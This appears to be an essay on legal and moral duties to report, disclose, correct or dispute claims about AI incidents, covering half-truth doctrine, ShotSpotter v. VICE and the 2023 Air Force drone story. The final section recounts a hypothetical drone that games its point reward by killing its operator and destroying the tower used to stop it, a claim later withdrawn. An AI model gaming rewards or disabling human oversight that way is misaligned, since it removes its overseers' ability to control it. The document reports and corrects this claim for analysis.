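# Duties to Report or Correct Public Statements about AI Safety Incidents

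## Incidents, public claims and the four duties they can raise

When someone says that an AI system has caused harm, several people usually have to decide whether to speak before anyone knows what happened. The company that built the system (the developer) may have logs but no contact with the person harmed, while the business that put it to use (the deployer) may know that person but have no logs. Outside researchers, journalists and regulators may have other parts of the evidence, or none. Hasty accusations can lead to defamation suits and hasty denials to fraud claims, but silence may leave other people exposed to the same fault.

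Defamation law, securities law, advertising law and the rules on candour towards regulators each cover some of these choices. A few new AI statutes cover others, and much depends on what companies have promised to do. The kind of event and the kind of statement made about it determine which rules apply.

### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the word "incident" only for events that have caused harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. These are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property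 rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. They include psychological harm, damage to a person's reputation and a firm's financial losses. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", a term that covers near misses.

Other specialists define incidents differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses, as the industrial safety literature does. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, include events whose only result was a policy breach. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared current definitions and found that databases and statutes also differ on whether an incident requires harm. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which means harm has occurred. The AI Incident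 Database, a public catalogue that takes submissions from anyone, also accepts "near harm", and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers one kind of deception by a model even if it hurt nobody.

Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gets into a hospital's appointment system without permission, and an engineer cuts it off before it reads or changes any records. The OECD would call this a hazard, while Wei and Heim would call it an incident. It would not trigger the European duty to report a serious incident. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree in public about whether there was an "incident".

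The AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harms, so an entry there shows only that somebody made an allegation. The OECD's monitor picks up incidents from reputable news outlets, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), so a mistaken news story could enter the record. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether one fault that recurs across many deployments counts as one incident or many, which matters when a company wants to call something "isolated".

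From here on, "incident" means an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, and "near miss" means an event that could have caused harm but did not. The hospital case is both, because the system acted outside its permitted bounds and could have caused harm but did not.

### Reporting, disclosing, correcting and disputing

Companies and their critics often run together four different acts, and a person can perform any one of them while neglecting the rest.

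Reporting means telling an authority. A legal duty to report normally falls on the developer or deployer and comes with a deadline. The EU's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and fifteen days otherwise. Outsiders seldom have a duty to report, and those who want to report have trouble doing so. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Many researchers did not know which channels existed, and some people posted their discoveries on social media instead.

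To disclose is to tell the public, or the people whom the incident affected. The developer or deployer could owe disclosure to users, patients or customers, and to investors if its shares trade publicly. A report to an authority does not replace disclosure, because the authority may keep it confidential, sometimes for good reason. Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems serve two conflicting aims, learning from failures and holding someone responsible for them. Staff who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. A system built for learning may receive reports of many more failures, but with less information about each made public.

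The duty to correct covers one's own earlier statements. Anyone who made a statement, including a journalist, researcher or regulator, could owe a correction to the people who may still be relying on it. Lawyers separate this duty from a duty to update. According to Akin Gump's *The Duties to Correct and Update*, a duty to correct may apply where a statement was materially false when made, and a duty to update where later events made it materially false. ("Material" means important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable person relying on the statement.) American courts accept the duty to correct more readily than the duty to update, which one federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, has not recognised at all. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the Seventh Circuit held that a company must correct a historical statement it had believed true "within a reasonable time" of learning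 otherwise (quoted in Inquirer Business' *Duty to correct vs duty to update*).

Disputing differs from the others because it concerns what somebody else said, and a company is nearly always free to choose whether to do it. A company might owe its customers a rebuttal if a false alarm were about to make them switch off something they need, but no general rule obliges it to answer critics. It can demand the withdrawal of a false statement of fact, and perhaps sue over it, but defamation law does not cover protected opinion, meaning a statement that neither states nor implies a fact that can be proved false. A rebuttal is also a public statement, and it may mislead even if every word is true, for example when a company attacks a small error in a critic's account while knowing that the main charge is correct.

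### Silence and half-truths

Under American law, people generally have no duty to volunteer what they know. Azmat (2025), in *Doing Things With Half-Truths*, calls this the first rule of disclosure in contract and tort, the law of private agreements and civil wrongs. Under the same law, anyone who chooses to share information must add to it if it would be misleading on its own.

Both parts were already present in *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an 1817 Supreme Court case that Langevoort (2025) retells in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*. Organ, a merchant, learned that the War of 1812 was over, which was bound to raise the price of tobacco, and bought a large quantity from Laidlaw without mentioning the news. The Court held that he had no duty to mention it. But Laidlaw had asked whether there was any news, and Organ, as the story goes, said nothing. The Court sent that part of the case back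 to determine whether Organ had deceived him.

A half-truth, or misleading omission, is a statement that gives a false impression because it leaves out a fact. Langevoort gives the example of a stranger who asks a local for directions to a restaurant. The local knows the restaurant has closed but gives accurate directions without saying so. He may not have committed fraud, but the stranger could reasonably think he was getting help. Speakers in business find such omissions easy to excuse. Langevoort cites psychological research in which people judged half-truths less blameworthy than outright lies because the words were technically true.

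The line between silence and half-truth has become sharper and more contested in securities law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not warned them about a coming international limit on sulphur in a fuel oil that its subsidiary stored. The company's shares fell 41% when it announced the damage in 2018. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" cannot support a private claim under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, even if regulations required the company to disclose the fact. Investors can still sue over half-truths, which the Court illustrated with a seller of land who tells a buyer about two possible new roads nearby but not about a third that might cut the property in half.

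Langevoort doubts that the two situations differ. The company had filed a formal account of the trends affecting its business, and a reader would assume the list was complete, as the buyer of the land would. Azmat objects more broadly that the Court focuses on strings of words when it should ask whether the speaker meant to conceal something material. The main question is how closely the missing fact must relate to what the speaker said. For example, a developer might publish a post about two failures of its model and omit a third, worse one. On Langevoort's reasoning, the post is a half-truth if readers would take it for a full list. A court that read *Macquarie* narrowly might find that the developer made two true statements and was merely silent about the third failure.

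A claim that begins with "we believe" can still mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the Court accepted that a company's stated belief in its own legal compliance could mislead investors if the company left out serious doubts among its lawyers. A developer runs a similar risk if it tells buyers of its shares "we believe our system was not at fault" while its own engineers think otherwise.

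*On the disclosure of half-truths and the duty to update* presents an economic model of securities disclosure in which managers disclose a wider range of what they know under a broad definition of half-truth than under a narrow one. This suggests that a strict rule against half-truths need not frighten companies into saying nothing, though a company facing an angry public after an accident may well behave differently from the managers in the model.

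### Legal, promised and moral duties

The rules discussed so far are legal and enforceable, but only within their scope. Securities law, for example, protects investors, so someone injured by a faulty system may get nothing from it.

A company can also bind itself through the commitments it publishes. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and managing severe risks from their models, and policies on receiving complaints and investigating failures. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public frameworks of 11 companies and found explicit reporting channels at six of them; about half the policies indicated a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Most of these commitments are to monitor for problems and receive reports. The survey has no category for a commitment to tell the public what went wrong, so a company could keep every commitment in it and still publish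 nothing. Breaking a commitment can be unlawful if buyers or investors relied on it, or if a statute such as SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework.

Moral duties can exist even where there is no legal duty or promise. The strongest ground for them is that the developer holds evidence nobody else can get, such as logs, records of changes to the model and the results of internal tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. But developers do not see everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding by Yan and colleagues (2025) that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in a set of generative AI cloud services. Deployers and users can therefore contribute evidence too.

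Reliance is another ground. A hospital that keeps using a system because its maker called it safe is trusting the maker with its patients' safety. Silence can also prolong the harm. Some flaws affect many companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports rarely pass them on, so one developer's silence may leave other developers' customers exposed.

Companies can have respectable reasons for holding back. Early facts are often wrong, and publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw can show attackers how to exploit it. Logs may contain private conversations, and removing the names does not reliably hide who wrote them. Lawyers worry that any admission will be used in court. Langevoort describes less respectable motives that look much the same from outside. Managers hope that the problem will go away, fear for their jobs, and expect that bad news will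 drive off customers and make everything worse.

Most of the respectable reasons for withholding information affect how much to say and to whom. Security may justify a confidential report instead of a public one, and privacy may justify leaving out the logs. A speaker who is uncertain should say so. Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies file initial, follow-up and final reports, and mark each entry in the initial report as known, estimated or unknown. Concern about litigation is morally the weakest of the four reasons, since it protects the speaker and not the people at risk. None of these reasons justifies repeating something the speaker knows to be false.

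### An invented week in March

A hypothetical company listed on a US stock exchange sells an AI agent that manages orders for pharmacies. On Sunday 1 March 2026, a pharmacy chain announces that the agent cancelled 40 insulin orders and that two patients died as a result.

On Monday 2 March the company's engineers search the agent's activity log and find no cancellations. The company says publicly, "Our agent did not cancel these orders." The statement is false, but the company believes it and has checked the obvious place. It would have done better to say that it had found no cancellations in the log it had examined so far, which would have stayed true all week.

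On Thursday 5 March an engineer finds a second log, which shows that the agent had cancelled 38 of the orders through a backup account. The engineer confirms the entries against the pharmacies' own records, and by the evening the chief executive knows. The duty to correct now applies. The company could have argued for more time if the log had been garbled or of doubtful origin, since courts, according to Akin Gump, hesitate when new information is unreliable. But this log is sound, and some pharmacies are still short of insulin. A "reasonable time" for telling investors might be a day or two, but the company has a moral duty to warn the pharmacies within hours. Any deadline for reporting to an authority is separate, and a press release would not meet it.

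On Friday 6 March a spokesperson, with the chief executive's approval, repeats Monday's sentence word for word. This is a different act from Monday's because the company now knows the sentence is false. It cannot defend itself by arguing that the public had already heard the claim on Monday. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that securities law forbids knowing, material misrepresentations even when they "merely confirm misinformation already in the marketplace". Cleverer wording would not help much either. "On Monday we searched the agent's log and found no cancellations" is accurate, but on Friday it is a half-truth because it omits what the company now knows.

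The company may still have something to dispute. Suppose it has also learned from the hospital that treated the two patients that both died of causes unrelated to insulin. It can say so on Friday, provided it has good evidence, respects the families' privacy and admits the 38 cancelled orders in the same statement.

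## ShotSpotter v. VICE: when criticism of a deployed system is a false statement of fact

A company that disputes a critic's account can also sue the critic. ShotSpotter, a California company that sells gunshot detection systems to American police departments, sued VICE for about $300 million in October 2021, after the news outlet reported that ShotSpotter altered evidence at the request of the police. A Delaware judge dismissed the case on 30 June 2022. About a month later, VICE corrected a claim that the judge had called substantially true.

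### The microphones and the murder charge

ShotSpotter, which has since renamed itself SoundThinking, places microphones around a city. Its software filters out sounds that are probably fireworks or helicopters, and employees listen to the rest and decide whether they are gunfire. The software locates a shot by comparing when the sound reached different microphones. The police get an alert with a map position and a street address within about a minute. The company can later prepare a longer forensic report for use in court.

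In May 2020 Michael Williams, a Chicago man in his sixties, took Safarian Herring to hospital with a gunshot wound to the head. Herring, who was 25, died two days later. Williams said somebody had fired into his car from outside. Prosecutors charged him with murder, partly on the basis of a ShotSpotter alert from a junction where a camera had filmed his car. His public defenders asked for a Frye hearing, at which a judge decides whether a forensic method is scientifically sound enough to use. They pointed out that the software had first classified the sound as a firework, and that the alert gave an address about a mile from the junction. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence and then dropped the case in July 2021, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail.

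VICE's *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* (2021) drew on the public defenders' motion and on two other prosecutions. In Rochester, New York, police shot Silvon Simmons in 2016 and charged him with firing first. The software had classified the sounds as a helicopter. After police contacted the company, ShotSpotter's staff found four gunshots, the number the police had fired, and later a fifth. In Chicago in 2018, an alert recorded two shots, and a review requested by police added five more, which prosecutors used against Ernesto Godinez. Jason Koebler, the editor-in-chief of VICE's technology section, promoted the article in three tweets that were much more heated than the article.

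ShotSpotter sued over fifteen statements: eleven from the article, the three tweets and an exchange on a VICE podcast. ShotSpotter (2021) said that it had already given VICE court records disproving the story, and that VICE had refused to retract it.

### What ShotSpotter had to prove

In *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022), the Delaware Superior Court set out the elements of defamation. A plaintiff must show that the defendant published a defamatory statement about the plaintiff and that others would understand it as defamatory. A public figure must also prove that the statement was false and that the defendant made it with actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. ShotSpotter did not dispute that it was a public figure.

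VICE asked for dismissal at the outset, so Judge Sheldon Rennie had to accept the facts ShotSpotter alleged and draw reasonable inferences in its favour. He could dismiss a claim only if ShotSpotter could not win on any reasonably conceivable version of those facts.

A statement is not legally false if it is substantially true. Judges compare the statement's effect on an average reader with the effect the exact truth would have had. If the "gist" or "sting" is the same, errors of detail do not make the statement false.

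VICE also relied on the fair report privilege, under a California statute that both sides accepted as applicable. The statute protects a "fair and true" report of a court proceeding. A report is "true" if it matches the proceeding, so a journalist who accurately reports an allegation in a court filing is protected even if the allegation turns out to be wrong.

The leading case on opinion is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (US Supreme Court, 1990). A newspaper columnist had written that a high-school wrestling coach lied under oath about a brawl at a match, and the newspaper defended this as opinion. The Court declined to exempt opinions, because someone who says "in my opinion Jones is a liar" still implies that he knows facts to back it up. On matters of public concern, the test is whether a reasonable reader could take the words to state or imply a fact that can be proved false. A court can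 determine from evidence whether a coach lied under oath, so his suit could go ahead. The Constitution still protects insults and exaggerations that nobody would take literally.

Courts also protect an opinion based on disclosed true facts, even a harsh one, because readers can judge for themselves whether the facts support it. The protection fails if the stated facts are false or the writer hints at other damaging facts. The Supreme Court said in *Milkovich* that even a writer who states the facts may imply a false fact by assessing them wrongly.

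### From the headline to "blatant corruption"

Judge Rennie held that the fair report privilege covered the headline "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI". He relied on testimony in the Simmons case by Paul Greene, a senior engineer at the company. A lawyer asked Greene whether staff changed a classification on a customer's instruction in the regular course of business. "It happens all the time," Greene answered, though he added that the company had refused some requests. The judge used a dictionary definition of "alter", to make different, and concluded that the testimony described a pattern of alterations.

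The judge reached a defensible result but could have given better reasons for it. The weakest part of the reasoning is its reliance on the dictionary. VICE wrote "alter evidence", a phrase people generally use for tampering, not for an expert who listens to a recording again and hears more. But Greene agreed under oath that staff changed classifications because the police told them to, which comes close to the headline even in its damaging sense. The article also described what had changed in each case and included the company's explanations.

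"Untested evidence" was a heading inside the article. Judge Rennie found it substantially true of Illinois courts, and noted that VICE had also reported the company's reply that its evidence had been admitted in 190 cases. Directly under the heading, VICE quoted a lawyer who said that a hearing for Williams would probably have been the first time an Illinois court formally examined the system's science and code. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, also called the technology untested, although he had been one of Williams's public defenders and was not neutral. ShotSpotter objected that its evidence had "repeatedly withstood" such hearings elsewhere. If so, the heading would be false as a claim about the whole country, but few people who read the text below it would interpret it that way.

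The ruling is less convincing about a later quotation, in which Godinez's lawyer told VICE that nobody had ever challenged the technology's reliability in court. The lawyer did not limit this claim to Illinois, and the same article described a New York judge who overturned Simmons's gun conviction because he found ShotSpotter unreliable.

Koebler's first tweet said that, according to court records VICE had obtained, police "all over America" were regularly asking ShotSpotter to "fabricate gunshots from thin air". Judge Rennie ruled that the tweet was protected opinion because it linked to the article, where readers could look at the basis for Koebler's interpretation and accept or reject it.

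This stretches the rule about disclosed facts a long way. Whether the police ask a company to invent gunshots is a factual question, and Koebler presented the answer as something the records established. In fact, Greene had testified that the police asked the company to search for additional audio. Koebler's second tweet is even harder to call opinion, because it wrongly told readers that a ShotSpotter employee had testified to police requests to "invent gunshots". A careful reader could discover the error by following the link to the transcript, but anyone who reads only the tweet will believe it. VICE argued that readers would recognise the fiery tone as opinion. That is a fair point about "This is horrifying and nuts", which ended the first tweet, but not about a report of what a witness said.

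The third tweet, about Simmons, ended with the words "blatant corruption." Judge Rennie compared the phrase to "blackmail" in *Greenbelt v. Bresler* (1970), where the Supreme Court held that readers would understand the word as an angry description of a developer's hard bargaining with a city, not as an accusation of a crime. "Corruption" is closer to a literal accusation when the target is a police contractor. But Koebler had listed the conduct he was condemning, and the two words added only his opinion of it. Critics were also expressing an opinion when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in November 2026.

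The earlier sentences of the tweet are more doubtful. Koebler called the evidence "fabricated" and wrote that the company and the police had "mysteriously deleted all audio recorded". But the jury had heard a copy containing all five alleged shots, and the company deleted the original afterwards under its usual procedures. The judge treated the tweet as a whole and did not rule on these claims separately.

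### The gunshot that stayed where it was

VICE's most serious charge was that, months after the shooting, a ShotSpotter analyst "changed the alert's coordinates" to a place near where the camera had recorded Williams's car. Most readers would conclude that the company had changed the gunshot's location to match the suspect's.

The original alert already included a map and coordinates for the junction, and only the street address was wrong. According to the company's explanation in the Associated Press' *Clarification* of March 2022, the coordinates fell inside a large park whose official address was about a mile away. The later forensic report kept the coordinates at the same junction and gave a better address.

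Judge Rennie nevertheless found VICE's statement substantially true. He wrote that the location "was in fact changed", since ShotSpotter had acknowledged in its complaint that it first gave the police the location of the park's entrance. He did not discuss the map. His conclusion is hard to defend under the test he had set out, because an average reader would think worse of a company that moved a gunshot to fit a murder charge, and so may have committed fraud, than of one that fixed a clerical problem with a street address.

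He could have dismissed the claim on a stronger basis. The public defenders had raised the changed location in their motion, and VICE cited the motion in the same passage. The ABA Journal's headline, *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*, attributed the claim to them. A court could have held that VICE fairly reported an allegation, although ShotSpotter would have replied that VICE stated this sentence as fact. Dismissal on that basis would not have implied that the allegation was true.

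The actual malice requirement would probably have defeated the claim anyway. ShotSpotter had to show that the people responsible for each publication seriously doubted its truth. It pointed to VICE's selective use of court records, its financial motive, its habit of choosing a storyline in advance, and its refusal to retract. Judge Rennie answered that much of the daily press has preconceived narratives, wants to make money and dislikes retracting. He distinguished an earlier California case in which an author said on television that a man had a drunk-driving conviction, despite having seen an arrest report that listed different charges. The judge held that VICE had no comparable "hard evidence" that it was wrong.

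Part of the judge's reasoning is circular, since he also held that VICE could not have been reckless about the coordinates because he had already found the statement not defamatory. But he said that sloppy reporting is not recklessness, and nothing in the opinion suggests that anyone at VICE knew of the mistake when the article came out. According to VICE, ShotSpotter disputed the facts only after publication.

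ShotSpotter also sued for defamation by implication, in which statements that may each be accurate create a false impression. It said VICE had implied that ShotSpotter conspired with police to frame Black men. For this kind of claim, the court required evidence that the publisher intended the defamatory meaning or recklessly disregarded it. ShotSpotter had failed to show recklessness about the truth, so it could not meet this higher standard.

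### VICE's correction

VICE's lawyers had the full alert for months before Judge Rennie ruled. ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022) includes a letter of 16 February with which ShotSpotter's lawyers sent VICE the alert and the forensic report. The motion also lists six publications, including a law review, the *Daily Mail* and the Associated Press, that corrected, clarified or withdrew their accounts between late January and early March.

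VICE's lawyer replied on 7 March that the difference between "address" and "coordinates" did not change the gist, and that events after publication had no bearing on malice. She also complained that ShotSpotter had never followed up on VICE's offer, made before the suit, to discuss the changes ShotSpotter wanted. If so, ShotSpotter handled its demand badly. A company should identify the false sentence and supply the document that disproves it. ShotSpotter's February letter did so, but it also accused VICE of alleging a conspiracy to frame innocent men, which VICE denied reporting.

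None of this gave VICE a good reason to leave the sentence uncorrected. Its lawyer's point about malice was a valid defence against damages, but VICE was still telling readers that a company had moved a gunshot's location to that of a murder suspect. VICE had a professional duty to correct the sentence from the day it could compare the two documents, whether or not a court could have made it pay damages.

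By 2 August 2022, VICE had added an editor's note acknowledging that ShotSpotter had identified the same intersection in both reports and clarifying that the Simmons jury had heard a copy of the deleted recording. VICE said it had received the court documents after publication, but did not say when. It also rewrote the passage about the coordinates, but kept a quotation from the motion that described ShotSpotter's output as "dramatically transformed" and its own line that the case "isn't an anomaly".

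ShotSpotter (2022) announced that VICE had "retracted the core allegations", and a later post by SoundThinking describes the dispute as resolved. Both accounts come from one party, and neither mentions a payment or settlement terms. VICE withdrew one allegation and clarified another, but the article keeps its headline and the phrases "Untested evidence" and "A pattern of alterations". ShotSpotter had also overstated its case in its first reply to the article, which called its forensic evidence "100% reliable", a claim few forensic scientists would make about any evidence.

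The Associated Press handled its correction better. It explained that the address had changed but the map position had not, and gave the company's reason. In the same notice, it corrected its report that a California judge had kept ShotSpotter evidence out of a trial, because the judge had later decided to admit the evidence. The AI Incident Database still lists the Williams case under a title that describes the audio as "used to convict" him, although no court convicted him in that case.

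The argument over coordinates also distracted from a more important problem with the murder case. Prosecutors believed that Williams had shot Herring inside the car, but ShotSpotter's contract with the Chicago police warned that the system usually could not detect shots inside vehicles, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. SoundThinking (2026) says that it told prosecutors this, unprompted, once it learned of their theory, and believes that doing so secured Williams's release. If so, the company did what a developer should do when people misuse its system's output, though it gives no dates, and Williams would have remained in jail during any delay. In early 2026 Chicago agreed to pay him $500,000, without any finding that the city was responsible.

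### Loudspeakers, lung drugs and safety tests

Criticism of an AI system often takes the form of a test result, and American courts have dealt with test results for other products. A company may sue over such a result for product disparagement, which concerns the quality of its goods and not its character. The company generally has to prove falsity, some degree of fault, and a specific financial loss.

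In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a loudspeaker maker sued over a statement in a *Consumer Reports* review that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, and that the reviewer must have known the difference. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the reviewer had chosen inaccurate words for something he really heard, and the law allows for errors of that kind. The Court accepted the lower courts' assumption that Bose had to prove actual malice, so it did not decide whether every disparagement case requires such proof.

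Judge Rennie could have handled the Williams claim the same way, by treating VICE's statement as false but made without malice. ShotSpotter would still have lost, but the ruling would have taken its evidence seriously, and VICE could not have believed that a judge agreed with the original story.

In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies' lungs sued over a scientific journal article that linked a rival's drug to a lower death rate. The rival had sponsored the study, and ONY argued that the researchers had left out important data and drawn unsound conclusions. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that courts should not settle such disputes. Under its ruling, scientists' conclusions do not support a false advertising claim if the data are not fraudulent, the data and methods are described accurately, and experts genuinely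 disagree on the question.

One claim in VICE's article fits this rule well. The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights organisation, found that 89% of ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago over 21 months led to no evidence of a gun crime. ShotSpotter replied that somebody may have fired a gun even if the police found no trace of it. The two sides disagreed about what the same police records meant, and ShotSpotter did not include the figure among its fifteen statements. The rule would not have protected a changed figure or a false description of how the Center got it. A researcher who publishes a safety test of an AI model is best protected if readers can see the prompts, the version of the model, the number of trials and the rule for counting a failure. The protection would cover what the researcher infers from the results, but not a false report of what the model did.

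### UnitedHealth v. Guardian

In July 2026 the same court dismissed a suit by a much larger company, the American health insurance group UnitedHealth, over a *Guardian* article about bonuses the company paid nursing homes for sending fewer residents to hospital. *UnitedHealth Group Incorporated v. Guardian News & Media LLC* (2026) applies New York law but cites the ShotSpotter decision several times. Judge Calvin Scott held that "secretly paid" was substantially true, because UnitedHealth had itself alleged that the contracts might not be public. UnitedHealth also objected that the article did not say the bonuses were for preventing *avoidable* hospital stays. The judge found that omitting the adjective did not make the article false, particularly as the *Guardian* had printed the company's explanation more than once.

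Judge Scott went further in what he allowed a critic to omit. The *Guardian* described a man with possible stroke symptoms who reached hospital about an hour late, after a nurse had waited for advice from a UnitedHealth clinician. UnitedHealth alleged that its clinician had repeatedly insisted that the man go to hospital and had telephoned to make sure he did. Judge Scott held that this would have made no difference to readers, since the nurse would still have consulted UnitedHealth first. That is doubtful, because most people would judge a clinician who hesitated quite differently from one who kept urging a transfer.

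A company that told investors about the same patient but omitted such an important fact would risk a claim for a half-truth. Critics have much more freedom because defamation law addresses misleading omissions mainly through the doctrine of implication, and New York requires a "rigorous showing" that the writer intended or endorsed the false inference. Judge Scott dismissed the case without prejudice, so UnitedHealth can refile.

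### The English alternative

English law makes it harder for a company to start a defamation case but easier to win one. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a business must show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, it serious financial loss. Claiming large damages is not enough. ShotSpotter might have struggled to show such a loss, because Chicago, its second-biggest customer in 2021, kept using the system until September 2024.

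A company that can prove the loss does not need to prove falsity or malice. The publisher must show that the statement was substantially true or establish another defence. One such defence, honest opinion, requires that the words were recognisably opinion, that the writer indicated their basis at least in general terms, and that an honest person could have held the opinion on facts existing at the time. "Blatant corruption" might qualify, but Koebler's account of what a witness had testified probably would not, because it is a statement of fact.

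*British Chiropractic Association v. Singh* (2010), an English case from before the Act, resembles "Untested evidence". A science writer had said there was "not a jot of evidence" for certain treatments. The Court of Appeal treated this as his opinion of the evidence, and the association dropped its suit. The 2013 Act later protected statements in peer-reviewed journals unless the author acted with malice.

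For the claim about the coordinates, VICE would have needed the public interest defence, which requires the publisher to show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. A court would have looked at how VICE checked the story. The defence can also lapse after publication. In *Banks v. Cadwalladr*, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr had said in a recorded talk that the political donor Arron Banks lied about his relationship with the Russian government. The High Court accepted her public interest defence for the first year, but held that it lapsed in April 2020, when the Electoral Commission accepted that investigators had found no evidence of crimes. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that Banks could recover damages for the period after that. Under this approach, VICE's position would have become much weaker in February 2022, when its lawyers received the alert. American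 courts, by contrast, consider the publisher's state of mind when the article first appeared.

### Who should bear the cost of a careless error

Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Defamation Suit Brought By ShotSpotter Against Vice Media* (2022) objected that VICE had to pay its own lawyers to defeat a 413-page complaint. Many American states have "anti-SLAPP" laws, which let defendants quickly end suits meant to silence them and often recover their costs, but Delaware's is very narrow. VICE could afford to fight, but a lone researcher who has found a fault in a company's system may delete a true report after the first legal letter. A customer might do the same, which is why Tesla's suits against car owners have worried consumer advocates. Such suits can keep safety information from the public without reaching a verdict, so judges have good reason to dismiss weak ones early.

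Early dismissal also burdens the company, which must make a plausible case about what a journalist knew before it can see the journalist's notes and emails. If the journalist was merely careless, the company recovers nothing, however much business it loses. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in 2021 that the actual malice rule now rewards publishers for not checking, because someone who never looked for contrary evidence can truthfully say that they had none. VICE's error fits his description closely, since the map was part of the same alert from which VICE printed a screenshot in its article.

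A company of ShotSpotter's size has remedies besides damages. ShotSpotter held a press conference and, by sending letters and documents, obtained corrections from six publications in under six weeks, though editors who knew about the $300 million suit may have responded faster than usual. A small firm or a person whom an article wrongly blamed for an accident would have had less success.

Some laws give publishers a reason to correct early and companies a reason to say exactly which sentence is wrong. In England, a publisher can offer a correction, an apology and compensation. If the other side rejects the offer, the publisher can use it as a defence unless the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement was false. California limits damages against certain news publications to provable financial losses unless the person complaining has demanded a correction and not received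 one. These laws have much less effect on a publisher that expects to win outright, as VICE did.

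## The AI drone that never killed its operator: correcting false alarms

VICE took more than five months to correct its claim about ShotSpotter's coordinates after its lawyers received the documents. In June 2023, it corrected a story about a US Air Force drone within five days, although no lawsuit could have forced it to, because American law does not let a government body sue for defamation. Many false alarms about AI also mislead the public without defaming anyone who could sue, so correction depends on the people who spread them.

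### From a conference talk to a killer drone

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a conference on air combat at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote up the conference for the society's website in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The speakers included Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations.

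Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* preserves the original write-up of Hamilton's talk. "We were training it in simulation", Hamilton said of a drone whose task was to find and destroy missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused to allow a strike. "So what did it do? It killed the operator." The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it. The society's writers introduced the account as "one simulated test".

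On the evening of 1 June, VICE reported in a headline that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation. Channel 4 reported that the article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines.

The denials came on Friday 2 June. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, as saying that the service had run no such simulation and that Hamilton had described a "hypothetical thought experiment". Hamilton contacted the society's magazine to say that he "mis-spoke", according to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*. The society added his explanation to its page and announced the change on Twitter with the word "UPDATED". By 6 June VICE had changed its headline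 to report that the official said he "misspoke", as Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) shows.

### Who was to blame, and what was left of the story

The Air Force and Hamilton gave different explanations. Hamilton said he had misspoken. Stefanek said that his comments "were taken out of context", and a spokesperson later told DefenseScoop that the service had responded to "inaccurate reporting" (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*). Hamilton's explanation is more convincing because he had said "we were training it in simulation" and "we trained the system", and no context would make those statements hypothetical. The Air Force could fairly complain about headlines that presented the simulation as fact and did not mention the colonel, but it was wrong to blame reporters who had quoted its officer correctly.

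The Air Force had a reputation to protect, so its denial was not proof, and fact-checkers drew different conclusions from it. Full Fact (2023), in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, warned that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run and had no details of where the thought experiment came from. It concluded only that there was no evidence for the event. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, rated the claim "False" for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, although Stefanek had not answered PolitiFact's questions. Full Fact's wording fits the evidence better, but the practical result is much the same because the claim had one source and he had withdrawn it.

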